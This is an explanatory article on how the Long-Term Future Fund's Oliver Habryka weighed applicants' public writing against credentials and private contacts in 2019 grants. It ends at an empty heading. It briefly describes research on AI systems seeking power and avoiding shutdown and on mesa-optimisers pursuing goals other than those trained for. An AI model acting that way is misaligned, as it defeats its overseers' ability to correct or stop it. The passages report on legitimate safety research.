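# Judging AI safety grant applicants by their public writing rather than credentials

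## The fund, and what Habryka said he looked for

People who fund research on AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, receive many applications from individuals who have no employer in the field. Funders can judge these applicants by credentials such as degrees, posts at known institutions and prizes, ask people who know them, or read their public forum posts, comments, reviews and papers. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a public forum on reasoning and AI, gave weight to public writing when he helped choose grants for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) in 2019, and he explained his choices at a length that is rare among grantmakers. His recommendations of Alex Turner and David Manheim show most clearly how he used public writing. It was one of several signals he considered, including referrals and personal contact.

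The LTFF pooled donations and made grants, many to individuals, to reduce catastrophic risks, above all from AI. It was one of the EA Funds, a group of donation funds in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find where money and effort do the most good. A small committee of fund managers, unpaid in 2019, recommended the grants. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that ran the funds, then checked the recommendations and paid out the money.

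CEA set up that committee in 2018 to replace a single manager. CEA's *Announcing new EA Funds management teams* named Matt Fallshaw as chair and Helen Toner, Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu as members. One reason CEA gave for the change was that several managers would have more personal networks through which to find grants. Habryka later wrote that the members were deliberately chosen to have networks that did not overlap, and that he was chosen partly for his European contacts and his work on online communities.

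The fund has since closed, and Habryka's role there is ending with it. Caleb Parikh, its last head, announced in August 2026 that he and the other managers were stepping back. In that announcement, the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, he still described Habryka as a fund member. The fund no longer takes applications or donations, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a new team under Lowe Lundin. According to EA Funds, the old fund made more than 820 grants over its lifetime, worth just under $35 million in total.

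Habryka still helps decide how the remaining money is spent. Parikh earmarked about $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, most of it to go through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Habryka launched in 2026. In his announcement of the platform, Habryka listed himself as one of the evaluators who recommend grants there and as chief executive of Lightcone Infrastructure. That organisation runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a forum for technical research, according to Impala's *Lightcone Infrastructure Inc*.

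### The April 2019 round

Almost 100 people and organisations applied in the round that the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) reported on the EA Forum, effective altruism's discussion site, in April 2019. Applications had been open for about a month when the fund unexpectedly received a donation of about $715,000, and its managers reopened them for two more weeks. They recommended 23 grants worth $923,150. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) paid 21 of them, worth $875,150, according to the fund's official payout page, *April 2019* (2019). Private donors funded the other two projects. One request did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals, and a donor funded the other project before CEA had decided.

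Each manager wrote up the grants that he or she was keenest on. Most of the write-ups by Habryka's colleagues ran to a few short paragraphs. Habryka, who counted 14 of the grants as his to explain, wrote far more. He said that funders in effective altruism tended to give little feedback, and that he wanted applicants to be able to predict his future decisions. He added that some grants had an easier public defence than the one he gave, but that he had tried to set down the reasoning that actually moved him. The write-ups are still his own account of his thinking.

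The committee began with a spreadsheet in which the managers and two advisers could each score applications from -5 to +5. They worked mostly alone and abstained where they had a conflict of interest. The managers then held video calls about every application that at least one of them liked, and agreed who would contact references or talk to the applicant. Habryka also discussed some of the grants one-to-one with other managers and with applicants. Scores changed a good deal during this process. Almost every successful application finished with at least two fairly strong supporters and a combined score above 3.

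Some managers disliked the result. Habryka thought the scoring favoured grants that everyone found vaguely good and nobody found exciting. Halfway through the month of review, the committee therefore asked each manager to propose how to spend 15 percent of the budget and, separately, how to spend 45 percent. Grants in a manager's 15 percent share went ahead mostly at that manager's discretion, unless another manager vetoed them. The committee then added grants from the 45 percent lists until the money ran out. If the budget was close to the $923,150 that the managers recommended, 15 percent was about $138,000, enough for four grants of $30,000.

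The new system gave more influence to a manager who had followed an applicant's posts for years when the other four had not. But in this round, both methods produced nearly the same list, with one grant added and one dropped.

### What builds trust

In the comments under the report, a reader asked why so many applications had failed, and Habryka replied with his fullest account of what he looked for. His first reason was that a plan sometimes looked good, but he did not have time to assess the person behind it. He said this probably explained why the grants leaned towards people the managers had already had some dealings with. Another reader objected that knowing a grantmaker should not be a key part of getting a grant, a complaint that others later turned into a charge of favouring insiders.

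He replied that he had never interacted directly with the recipients of about 6 of his 14 grants. He wrote that second-degree connections, people whom both he and the applicant knew, did matter a lot. Someone on the committee had such a connection for the large majority of applications. It also mattered whether the applicant had shown good judgement in public discussions, for instance on LessWrong and the EA Forum. Referrals from people the managers trusted also counted for a good amount.

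The figure of 6 in 14 shows that applicants did not need to have met Habryka, but it also means that he had dealt directly with roughly 8 of the 14. He did not say how many of the 6 he knew only from their writing, rather than through a mutual acquaintance.

In his best example, Habryka used public writing to judge a referee rather than the applicant. Tyler Cowen, an economist and prolific blogger who runs the grant programme Emergent Ventures, had recommended one applicant. Habryka's only direct contact with Cowen had been an email exchange around 2015, but he had read a lot of Cowen's online writing and thought that it showed broadly good judgement, as did Cowen's own grantmaking. The referral therefore counted in the applicant's favour, though less than it might have, because Habryka did not know how freely Cowen gave recommendations. In 2026, Habryka recommended a similar approach to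 donors on Lightcone Commons who did not yet trust any of its evaluators. He advised them to set aside about 10 hours, partly to read the evaluations and partly to read what the evaluators had written elsewhere.

Habryka explained that he defined past interactions with applicants very broadly, to include mutual acquaintances, online exchanges, and having seen someone show good judgement in public. Without any of these, he often found it very hard to tell whether an applicant was competent.

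Habryka's answer did not mention degrees or university posts, but academic affiliations did come up elsewhere in the round. Zhu mentioned an applicant's summer of research at the New England Complex Systems Institute, and Wage wrote up a postdoctoral position at Harvard. Both also gave other reasons. Zhu said that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with his applicant, and Wage cited the good impression of an academic whom the managers trusted.

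Habryka valued the forums for more than vetting people. At a question session in December 2020, someone asked the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) what they would do with $1 billion. Habryka suggested spending about $100 million over ten years to expand LessWrong and the EA Forum and to pay researchers who worked mainly on them. Other researchers would evaluate their work to keep them accountable. He included this among his "really random guesses".

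### The cost of vetting a stranger

When a plan demanded real skill, as most did, Habryka estimated that judging an applicant with no public record and no mutual acquaintance took an extra 5 hours, and often 10. Managers had to get in touch, interview the applicant, collect testimonials and think the case through. If they skipped that work, he expected the average grant to do more harm than good. He was answering a reader who had suggested that managers short of time should judge proposals blind, on the quality of the plan alone.

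Habryka's estimate contains a small arithmetic error. He said that vetting 100 strangers at 5 to 10 hours each would take 250 to 500 hours, and that one could perhaps halve this because the managers would have rejected about 50 applications at an earlier stage. Vetting 100 people would take 500 to 1,000 hours, so 250 to 500 hours is already the correct figure for the remaining 50. At 160 working hours a month, that is full-time work for between one and a half and three people over the month of review, on top of the roughly 80 hours that the round took anyway. His conclusion that the work would need about two full-time staff still holds.

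If the managers already knew 20 of those 50 people well enough from their posts to have a view of their judgement, the extra work would shrink to 30 people, or 150 to 300 hours. Somebody still had to read the posts, though. Habryka had done much of that reading while running LessWrong, but a manager who did not follow the forum would have to start from the first post, and the time spent reading would count as much as time spent interviewing.

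One small grant shows how little time Habryka had. Orpheus Lummis received $10,000 to study machine learning and AI safety before starting a PhD. According to the Long-Term Future Fund, Habryka called this the grant he was probably least confident about. The fund had already paid for an event that Lummis ran, and people had spoken well of it, but Habryka had seen no clear evidence about Lummis's judgement and had not had time to look into the reviews of their work. He wrote that he would probably have talked to Lummis more if he had had even slightly more time. He went ahead partly because the sum was the smallest of the round and the project seemed unlikely to do serious harm.

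The reader who had proposed blind review was not persuaded by the estimate of hours and replied that two people working full time for a month was a reasonable amount of work for giving out nearly $1 million. The reader added that if CEA could not find people to do it, perhaps the job paid too little or the community valued it too little, and perhaps EA Funds should not be distributing so much money.

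Habryka agreed that the field badly needed more people who could assess grants. He had earlier argued that insisting on full-time managers would make the decisions worse, because very few people with a record of good judgement were free of other full-time jobs. He added that sending the money elsewhere would not clearly help, because most other funders in effective altruism gave out even more money per member of staff. By his rough figures, the Open Philanthropy Project, a much larger funder, had 15 to 20 people assessing at least $100 million of grants a year, which is $5 million to $7 million each. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, had about 10 people for $20 million, or $2 million each.

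The reader's request looks modest next to those numbers. Two people working for a month on $923,150 comes to about $5.5 million per person per year, which is close to Open Philanthropy's ratio and means far fewer staff per dollar than at GiveWell. Habryka nonetheless believed that the LTFF assessed its grants more thoroughly per dollar than almost any other funder in the field. He argued partly that its managers had to keep up with the field for their other work anyway. His claim depends on counting those hours, which the fund did not pay for. He was open to hiring someone part-time to help with interviews and background research, but was unsure who would manage them and whether the salary would be worth it.

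### Interviews, joint work and forum posts

More hours would not have settled the matter for Habryka, because managers would spend many of them on interviews, which he thought poorly of. He wrote that in a grant interview the applicant tries to seem competent while the manager tries to find out whether they are. He considered a few hours of working with someone on a problem much better evidence. He compared this with hiring, where he thought work tests predict performance better than interviews do, though he cited no study. He said most of what he knew about people in the field came from settings where they were trying to solve something, and hardly any from parties, contrary to what another reader had supposed. He still saw a problem with how applicants present themselves in 2026, when he wrote that they have reason to pitch themselves aggressively, which often makes evaluation "adversarial".

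Some of this argument carries over to forum posts. A person who wrote a post two years before applying was probably not trying to win a grant with it, so the pressure that spoils an interview is mostly absent. A post on a technical problem can show how its author works on it, and the comments show how the author takes correction. Habryka mentioned discussions on the EA Forum and LessWrong alongside his work with colleagues at various organisations.

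The rest applies only to working together. A collaborator sees someone's false starts, their pace, and what they do with a task they did not choose. Public writing can hide all of this, because the writer picks the topic, takes as long as they like, and can leave the failures unpublished. Once applicants know that a fund manager reads the forum, some of them will also start writing for him, and their posts will then have the same weakness as an interview.

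## Two grants that rested on public writing: Alex Turner and David Manheim

Alex Turner was in the third year of a computer science doctorate when he applied to the LTFF in early 2019. He studied under Prasad Tadepalli at Oregon State University, as interviewer Daniel Filan noted on the podcast AXRP (2021). He was supporting himself by teaching, and he asked for one or more terms of funding so he could spend more time on alignment research. The managers recommended a grant of $30,000.

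Turner planned a thesis on AI systems that pursue a goal without taking it to extremes and that let people correct them. He had spent the previous summer on one part of this problem, impact measures, which are formulas that penalise an AI system for large side effects. The aim is for people to be able to describe a task imperfectly and still get useful work without a disaster. Turner's version, Attainable Utility Preservation, penalises the system for changing its own ability to achieve a range of randomly generated goals. He wrote in his application that, under a good measure, an AI built to produce as many paperclips as possible should stop after a few thousand.

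### What Turner's posts could and could not settle

Habryka's reasons for the grant, which the Long-Term Future Fund published, were mostly about how Turner worked. Turner had been teaching himself mathematics in public. He read many textbooks, reviewed them on LessWrong, and early on asked other users what to study. His reviews eventually ranged from topology and functional analysis to Euclid's *Elements* and a manga guide to physiology, according to the list of posts on his website.

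Habryka also liked that Turner had started on open problems well before he had studied the long list of mathematical subjects that people in the field often name as the foundation for alignment research. Turner wrote up his hypotheses clearly, asked for feedback early, and quite quickly made what Habryka considered novel contributions. By then he had also collaborated with the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Habryka wanted many other people to do the same, and hoped the fund would support those who did.

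A stranger could have checked most of this by reading Turner's dated posts in order. His place on a doctoral programme showed much less about how he worked, and Habryka did not list it among his reasons.

The posts did not convince Habryka that the research would succeed. He thought work on impact measures was very unlikely to make much concrete progress on what he saw as the core problems of alignment, and various researchers he had talked to agreed. But others whose judgement he trusted were excited about Turner's work, and he mostly deferred to them because he did not spend enough time on alignment research to put much weight on his own view of the topic. Without their endorsement, he wrote, he would probably not have recommended the grant, or at least not one so large. He would have worried about drawing attention away from better approaches and bringing philosophical assumptions he found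 dubious into a small field.

Habryka therefore asked readers to take the grant as an endorsement of Turner's way of working, not of his research direction. The posts had persuaded him that Turner learned fast and used criticism well, but he relied on other researchers for the view that the topic deserved $30,000. He said that an applicant with the same posts but no such supporters would probably have received less, or nothing.

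The two kinds of evidence may have overlapped, because the researchers who vouched for Turner could have formed their opinions by reading his published ideas. Habryka did not name these researchers or explain how they had reached their view.

### David Manheim, and a field closed to outsiders

In the August 2019 round, Habryka recommended a grant in a field where he felt unable to defer to the experts. David Manheim, a policy researcher, received $30,000 for two to three months of work on international relations. He wanted to use several models side by side to understand how states, companies and other groups might act as stronger AI systems arrive. The project extended work on biological weapons that he had done for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford, and in support of planning at Open Philanthropy. It was one of 13 grants that add up to $409,197. (The fund's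 own totals are higher and do not match each other: the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) gave $439,197 in its forum report, while its official payout page, the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), gives $415,697.)

Habryka was not excited by the project. He expected academic work on international relations to be much lower in quality than work in most sciences, partly because researchers in the field can run few experiments. He admitted he had read little of it and held this view with some hesitation.

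His other worry was about biosecurity, the effort to prevent catastrophic pandemics and biological attacks, in which Manheim had done his earlier work. Habryka thought the field was valuable, but mainly because of private conversations that he found hard to summarise. People in the field were usually reluctant to tell him which discoveries alarmed them, or which arguments had led them to choose it over other threats. He feared an information cascade, in which people share their conclusions but not their reasons and become more confident because others seem to agree, so that everyone can hold the same belief when hardly anyone has examined the case for it.

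This secrecy may be justified, since a detailed account of a dangerous discovery could help someone misuse it. But it also meant that neither Habryka nor any other outsider could evaluate the biosecurity specialists' reasoning, so he felt he could not defer to them on specific questions. With Turner's grant, he had been willing to defer to other alignment researchers on impact measures despite his own doubts.

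He trusted Manheim's judgement, and some of the evidence he gave for it was public. Manheim wrote interesting comments and blog posts on LessWrong and elsewhere. Manheim had also seen a very terse post by the researcher Scott Garrabrant on Goodhart's law (the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it), and had worked with Garrabrant to turn it into a paper.

Habryka also considered Manheim's credentials. Manheim had completed a doctorate in public policy and decision theory at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that Habryka called unusually innovative. Manheim worked with the biosecurity teams at FHI and Open Philanthropy. He was also a superforecaster, a title for people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, which Habryka thought predicted good judgement in general. Habryka had also privately heard good things from people Manheim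 had mentored who were working on catastrophic risks or preparing to.

Habryka singled out Manheim's public record, without which, he wrote, "I likely wouldn't be recommending this grant". He added that he would be fairly hesitant to recommend a similar grant in future if Manheim suddenly stopped taking part in public discussion. He did not say the same of Manheim's doctorate or forecasting. This doesn't show that the writing alone would have been enough, since Habryka never considered an applicant with Manheim's posts and none of his other qualifications.

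Habryka did not draft these write-ups alone, so their exact wording calls for a little caution. He and Ben Pace, a colleague at LessWrong, divided the grants in both rounds between them, wrote first drafts separately, and revised them until they matched Habryka's thinking. Habryka also warned readers that he criticised almost every project he funded, and that his criticisms should not give them a poor impression of the grants. His coolness about Manheim's plan was therefore less unusual than it looks in isolation.

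As with Turner, he was backing the person. He told Manheim to feel free to work on whatever projects he thought best. He wanted to keep Manheim from having to take an unrelated job, such as teaching at a university.

### Two reasons to value openness

Habryka valued Manheim's public writing both as evidence of good judgement and because it let other people interested in the same topics engage with his ideas. The second benefit ends when the writing stops, which helps explain Habryka's hesitation about a future grant. That hesitation would be odd if the writing mattered only as evidence, since years of old posts would still show Manheim's judgement after he stopped posting. Habryka therefore seems to have wanted the money partly to keep a researcher working in the open.

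He had made a similar point in April about Ozzie Gooen, who was building forecasting software. According to the Long-Term Future Fund, Gooen had been writing up his thinking for others to read, and Habryka expected people to be able to build on it even if the software never found users. A funder who expects many projects to fail has good reason to value such writing, because others can still use the reasoning published by a failed project.

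Work posted online does not always get read. AI Safety Camp, a research retreat for newcomers, received $41,000 in the August round, and Habryka was less certain about it than about his other recommendations that round. Participants in the second camp had all produced something, such as a paper or a code repository, but he could find no sign that alignment researchers had commented on any of it. He thought this was partly because the formats took so long to engage with. He considered feedback on research directions one of the most important things for people new to the field. Turner's textbook reviews and short write-ups were much easier to respond to.

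Good writing did not always persuade Habryka to make a grant. Jess Whittlestone received $75,080 for research on AI policy at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Her blog was one of the main reasons he was excited about the grant, and he found useful ideas in her papers. But the Long-Term Future Fund reported that he thought the grant might not have happened if he had been the only manager. Other managers were keener, mainly, he thought, because they had seen her work over several years and trusted her judgement.

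### Joar Skalse and a shared paper

Joar Skalse, an Oxford undergraduate about to start the last year of a degree in computer science and philosophy, received $10,000 to improve his machine learning skills. The case for the grant rested mainly on a paper he had co-written about mesa-optimisers, AI systems that through training come to pursue their own goals, which may differ from the ones their developers trained them for. Habryka thought the paper was probably the second most important piece of writing on alignment from the previous 12 months, and was surprised that people with so little research experience had written it.

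Habryka had much less need to rely on others in Skalse's case. Researchers he respected had praised the paper, but he had also used its terminology himself for months, and it had clarified his thinking about whether a system like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, could become dangerous if someone made it much larger. He considered this kind of conceptual clarification the most important type of alignment research. So he could endorse Skalse's kind of work as well as trust Skalse as a person, and he had not been able to do both with Turner. He was also pleased that the paper had come out as a series of blog posts, which made it much more accessible, and that Skalse was writing further thoughts online.

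A shared paper is weaker evidence about any one of its authors, though. Habryka did not know exactly what Skalse had contributed, but he had the impression that every author had put in significant effort except Garrabrant, who had supervised. A series of posts under one person's name mostly avoids this problem.

### What Turner did next

Turner worked on impact measures until 2022. His method first succeeded in tiny simulated worlds, for example one in which an AI had to reach a goal without getting a crate permanently stuck in a corner. In 2020 he showed that it also worked in larger and more chaotic environments, in a paper that the machine learning conference NeurIPS selected for a spotlight. A year later, NeurIPS also gave a spotlight to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, in which Turner and his co-authors proved that in many simple environments, most goals make it optimal for an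 agent to keep its options open, for instance by avoiding being shut down.

The academic record is strong, but Turner's own verdict is mixed. In October 2024, he wrote on his website that he was proud of the work on impact measures but that it "has not yet mattered" for advanced AI. He had expected progress to come through robots and simulated games, but it came through language models instead. He now found it hard to imagine that a robot built on a language model would understand a request to clean a room and still smash the vases to finish sooner. He thought his method might still help make AI agents check with people before taking drastic actions, or that simply asking the agents to check might be enough.

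This fits Habryka's low expectations of the topic but doesn't show that his reasons were right. Habryka had objected to the work's philosophical assumptions, while Turner's main point was that AI had developed differently than he expected.

Turner has doubts about the power-seeking paper too. It treats the reward a system receives in training as the system's goal, which he now considers a mistake, and he sometimes fantasises about retracting the paper. Philosophers have also questioned how much we can learn from such results. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines whether such theorems, including Turner's, bear on how likely AI is to soon threaten humanity's existence.

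The work that best justifies Habryka's trust in Turner may be unrelated to the grant. In 2023 Turner popularised steering vectors, which change a language model's output by adding numbers to its internal activity while it runs. For example, adding a vector built from the contrast between "love" and "hate" makes the text more positive. MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers, says in its profile *Alex Turner* that the technique is now a staple. By November 2023 he was a research scientist at Google DeepMind. In *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, Kanchwala (2026) reports that he resigned in 2026 over the company's deal with the Pentagon, which he said lacked safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

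By then Turner had largely left LessWrong, the forum where Habryka had noticed him. He moved from theory to experiments at the end of 2022, partly because he was tired of arguing on LessWrong and partly because a colleague had persuaded him that arguing online achieved little. On his forum profile, he now says that he does not use LessWrong much and directs visitors to his own website, where he still publishes. A fund manager who looked only at forum activity would miss that work.

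Turner's career does not prove that Habryka's approach worked. He already had a place on a doctoral programme, a DeepMind collaboration and the support of researchers Habryka trusted, so his public writing may not have been the signal that predicted his success. He also had a teaching income, and might have done much the same research more slowly without the grant. Sempere reviewed Turner's round but not Manheim's in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), and kept nearly all the individual ratings private.

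Even if both grants clearly succeeded, they would be weak evidence that public writing helps funders choose well. If half of all plausible applicants went on to do good work, a funder who picked two at random would see both succeed a quarter of the time. To find out whether public writing helps, a funder would also need to know what happened to the applicants who wrote well but were turned down, and to those who were funded without having written anything.

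## Grants through private contact, and the charge of favouring insiders

Many of the people the fund supported in 2019 had written little in public. A reader pointed this out in the comments under the August report of the Long-Term Future Fund. Most recipients of independent AI safety research grants in the last two rounds had little or no online presence, the reader wrote, and Turner and Manheim seemed to be the only exceptions. The reader would have looked first to people who left interesting posts and comments about AI safety on LessWrong, and named John Wentworth, Steve Byrnes, Ofer G., Morgan Sinclaire and Evan Hubinger as examples. The reader suggested five possible explanations:

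1. People who contributed to LessWrong were not applying.
2. The people who worked in private were better.
3. The people who worked in private had more credentials, such as a Hertz Fellowship (an American award for doctoral students) or experience in mathematics contests.
4. Fund managers were more receptive offline, where it was also easier to network.
5. Fund managers did not follow online discussions closely.

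The reader's count was slightly harsh, because Joar Skalse had co-written a series of posts on mesa-optimisers. His grant, however, was for training rather than research.

Habryka mostly accepted the first explanation. He replied that he too was most excited about people who discussed alignment online, but relatively few of them had applied. He added that he and the reader might also disagree about which online contributions showed competence. Some grantees had come through Alex Zhu, another fund manager, who networked a lot with people interested in alignment. Habryka said this selected for slightly different qualities, but he thought the results were still pretty good given how few applicants wrote online.

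Only the managers could check this explanation, because the fund did not publish a list of the people it turned down. One of the five writers the reader had named gave it some support by saying that he had applied once, without much effort.

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, thought the reader was seeing too little of the field, because most alignment researchers posted little or nothing on LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum. Anyone who followed only LessWrong, he wrote, probably had a distorted picture. He also thought that the people at private research retreats or at institutes such as FHI were better on average than those who posted about AI safety on LessWrong. But he was sure that the managers were not neglecting online writers. He expected Habryka, at least, to have a strong bias towards funding people who liked to use LessWrong, if their research was equally good.

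The reader asked Kulveit how many people were seriously trying to do alignment research without pay and without posting, and guessed 10 to 20. The reader also saw no easy way into the private discussions, because some workshops were invitation-only, some cost too much to travel to, and some programmes had entry conditions the reader did not meet. For someone in that position, a forum may be the only place to show a funder any work.

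### The grants that came through Alex Zhu

Over the two rounds, Zhu wrote up six grants, worth $163,000 in total, to individuals who were doing AI safety research or preparing for it. Three of them, for $30,000 each, were in the April round of the Long-Term Future Fund. All three went to people doing what Zhu called deconfusion research, which tries to make vague ideas about AI precise enough to work with. Nikhil Kunapuli was studying how ecosystems survive constant mutation, hoping to learn how an AI system could explore safely. Anand Srinivasan wanted to prove what a given AI system could and could not represent internally. David Girardo was working on the basic elements of abstract concepts, drawing on category theory and neuroscience.

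Zhu gave nearly the same reasons each time. He found the research directions promising, and he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with the recipient. Girardo also had a recommendation from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on alignment theory. None of the three write-ups cited a post or paper on AI safety by the recipient.

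Srinivasan had founded a software company with Zhu and, as its chief technology officer, had managed its six engineers for two years. Habryka considers working with someone much better evidence than interviewing them, and by that standard Zhu had excellent grounds for judging Srinivasan. But donors reading the report could not check those grounds for themselves, whereas they could read Turner's textbook reviews.

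Zhu arranged for MIRI researchers to assess the quality of all three people's work, though the fund did not promise to publish their findings. MIRI also received a $50,000 grant in the same round.

In August, Zhu recommended grants to Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel ($30,000) and Alexander Siegenfeld ($20,000) on similar grounds. He had talked with both and was impressed by how clearly they thought. MIRI had offered Gietelink Oldenziel an internship, and Benson-Tilsen recommended Siegenfeld, a doctoral student in physics at MIT. The last of the six grants went to Stag Lynn.

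### Connor Flexman and Stag Lynn

Habryka also made a grant that rested mostly on private knowledge. Connor Flexman received $20,000 in April for independent research with John Salvatier, who was developing ways for experts to pass on their skills to people in other fields. Habryka said he was more hesitant about this grant than about most of the others because he was the main person on the committee behind the recommendation, lived in the same group house as Flexman, and had not personally seen "concrete, externally verifiable evidence" of Flexman's judgement and competence.

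Habryka went ahead with the grant because he and others he had talked to thought Flexman could become a strong generalist researcher, and because Salvatier strongly recommended him. Salvatier had originally asked for money to hire Flexman, but Habryka chose to pay Flexman directly so that Flexman could move to other research if the collaboration did not work out. Habryka also thought the grant was very unlikely to do significant harm.

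Flexman's grant shows that Habryka treated a lack of public evidence as a reason for doubt, but one that a strong referral and his own impressions could outweigh.

Lynn received $23,000 in August to spend a year improving his technical skills. Zhu thought this would help reduce catastrophic risks more than finishing an undergraduate degree would, although he did not yet know which projects Lynn would take on. Because Zhu and Lynn shared a home when the fund made the grant, the report also included an assessment by Habryka.

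Much of the case for Lynn rested on a credential, his strong results in mathematics olympiads, which included a gold medal in Latvia's national competition in 2015. Habryka wrote that he generally considered success in such contests one of the best available predictors of who would make intellectual progress on the core problems of AI safety. In April he had recommended $28,000 to give olympiad medallists copies of a novel about scientific thinking, partly because he believed the contests selected strongly for intelligence. Habryka could give a medal great weight while giving a degree little, which at least partly supports the reader's third explanation.

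Habryka had other evidence about Lynn too. Lynn had helped two summer programmes for gifted school students find strong participants, and had suggested changes to what they taught. Habryka had also dealt with him directly and thought he was good at independent strategic thinking. Lynn had therefore shown his ability through real work, but mostly to people already in the network.

### Favour to acquaintances

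Habryka openly defended a preference for insiders in his write-up of a $30,000 grant to Tegan McCaslin. She had left the research group AI Impacts, and received the grant in April to study how AI might develop. Habryka argued that it is easier to move someone who has already proved trustworthy and skilled than to find someone new, and compared this with advice that the start-up investor Y Combinator gives to companies. He wrote that an equally skilled outsider would need a few years to understand the community and earn its trust. He had read a little of McCaslin's research and found it promising, but said this was not why he recommended the grant.

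His argument is reasonable for a single grant, because the managers knew more about McCaslin than about a stranger. But applying it to many grants can keep outsiders out. Someone who needs several years to earn the community's trust may also need money to live on in the meantime, and the fund was more likely to support people who already had that trust.

The fund's main safeguard was disclosure. Habryka told a reader that when a manager had a possible conflict of interest, that manager or a colleague who suspected it left a note beside the application in the shared spreadsheet. The other managers then decided whether that person should withdraw from voting. If the person's vote had affected the result, the published write-up described the conflict and sometimes included a second manager's assessment, as with Lynn. Any manager could also veto a grant.

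These rules were informal. The fund had no precise definition of a conflict of interest, and the other managers had so far always agreed with the person concerned about whether to withdraw. Habryka said CEA was drafting a stricter policy on managers who recommended grants to their own organisations, but that it would not cover most of the personal connections he had in mind. The reader said the report should have included this information. Habryka agreed that it was important, and said he had felt odd about emphasising such an informal procedure.

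Flexman's grant shows how little disclosure could change. Habryka disclosed that he and Flexman shared a house, but he did not leave the decision to others, and by his own account the grant was made on his recommendation. Readers could discount his opinion only after the committee had made its choice.

A better answer to the complaint is that the five managers had deliberately separate networks, which made them less likely to share a blind spot. But a manager may still favour his own contacts, and his colleagues will know too little about those people to object. April's voting system made this easier because each manager controlled a 15 percent share. Zhu's three April grants came to $90,000, which would have fitted within that share.

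### English, and a forum run by the assessor

Reading what people post online seems fairer to strangers than relying on acquaintances, but it favours those who write in English and on the sites a manager reads. Habryka came close to saying so when he recommended $50,000 in April for Kocherga, a Moscow community centre that held rationality events for roughly 100 people a week. He was somewhat concerned that he knew of no major insights or unusually talented people from the Russian community, but suspected the language barrier was a large part of the reason. He also said he did not know how to weigh interesting ideas that never reached the projects he cared about most.

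His response was to bring Russian speakers into the English-speaking world. He expected the vast majority of progress in the kinds of work he felt able to evaluate to happen there, and he hoped the grant would help talent and ideas flow towards it. Even his evidence about Kocherga came partly from its team's LessWrong post, which persuaded him that they ran their space well and valued careful thinking. He would have found it much harder to judge a team that did equally good work but described it only in Russian.

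The forums also leave out parts of the English-speaking field. One of the writers the reader had named agreed with Kulveit that the AI Alignment Forum gave a better picture of current research than LessWrong did. But he thought even the Alignment Forum leaned towards MIRI's style of work and away from that of laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind.

Habryka also ran LessWrong. If researchers learn that good posts there can help them get $30,000, more of them will post, and the forum will become more useful and prominent. Nobody in the exchange about online presence called this a conflict of interest. Kulveit came closest when he predicted that Habryka would favour LessWrong users, but he said this to defend the managers against the suggestion that they ignored people online.

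Running the forum saved Habryka time in judging its writers. He was also open about this work, and explained in his write-up about Ozzie Gooen's forecasting software that he had chosen to work on the forum because he thought better online platforms could speed up intellectual progress. But that belief was a reason for others to check his judgement of forum writers, since someone who has spent years building a forum is likely to think well of the people who make it succeed.

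### Experts outside the movement

A critic on the EA Forum later made the broader complaint that effective altruism preferred to learn from people who shared its values and called themselves effective altruists, even when the main experts were elsewhere. This could lead funders to support friends, or friends of friends, instead of seeking out expertise. The critic had experience in how pandemics spread through the air, and was stunned by how few real experts the movement had in the subject despite giving it so much attention. Other experts shared the concern, according to the critic, who did not know how widespread the problem was.

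A fund manager found this too general to interpret and asked for examples of pandemic grants that the fund should not have made, or of good applications that it had rejected. The critic preferred to discuss individual grants in private. That is understandable, since naming a weak grant also means naming a person, but it meant other readers had no examples to check.

The complaint is still plausible, because both routes described so far could miss such experts. A specialist in airborne disease may publish in medical journals, never post on LessWrong, and have no friends in common with a fund manager. The journal articles are public writing too, but a manager without training in the subject cannot judge them as easily as Habryka could judge a review of a mathematics textbook.

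The fund did add expertise in its main field. Zhu left in early 2020, and the managers who joined later that year had backgrounds in AI safety research, according to the fund's *Long Term Future Fund September 2020 Grants* (2020). Their backgrounds made it easier to judge technical work on AI without a mutual friend, but not work on pandemics.

One public policy specialist complained that the fund invited policy applications but rarely supported new projects, and knew of five seemingly competent applicants who got nothing. Habryka replied that he was probably the manager most sceptical of policy work. According to another comment from the fund's side, almost all policy applicants asked not to have a public write-up, so the managers often referred the good ones to private donors. Publicity can harm such work, and people who do it well may have little to show a funder who looks for open discussion.

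### Would blind review have been fairer?

In April a reader had proposed blind review, which would also have addressed favouritism. Habryka had objected to this on the grounds that most plans depended on the skill of the person behind them.

An experiment in academic publishing shows how strongly names can affect reviewers. For *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Huber, Inoua, Kerschbamer and colleagues invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the same finance paper, which a Nobel laureate had written with a little-known junior colleague. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23 percent recommended rejection, compared with 48 percent of those who saw no name and 65 percent of those who saw only the junior author's name.

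This is good evidence that a manager who recognises an applicant may read the same plan more generously. It does not refute Habryka, because those reviewers were judging a finished paper and could read the whole argument regardless of who wrote it. A grant application describes work that does not yet exist, and the applicant's earlier work is some of the best evidence about whether it will turn out well.

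Blind review would also have removed the evidence that public writing provides. Lynn's application would have suffered because even Zhu did not know which projects Lynn would pursue. Turner's and Manheim's would have suffered too, because Habryka had backed the researchers rather than their plans. Blind review would have favoured people who write persuasive proposals, and they don't always do good research.

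As a compromise, the fund's managers, who already scored applications, could have scored each plan without a name and then again after learning who the applicant was. A large increase would have shown that the score depended mostly on reputation, and a colleague could then have asked the manager to explain it. Some applicants would have been easy to recognise anyway, because Turner described the impact measure he had invented and Gooen named his own software.

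### Sempere's look at the results

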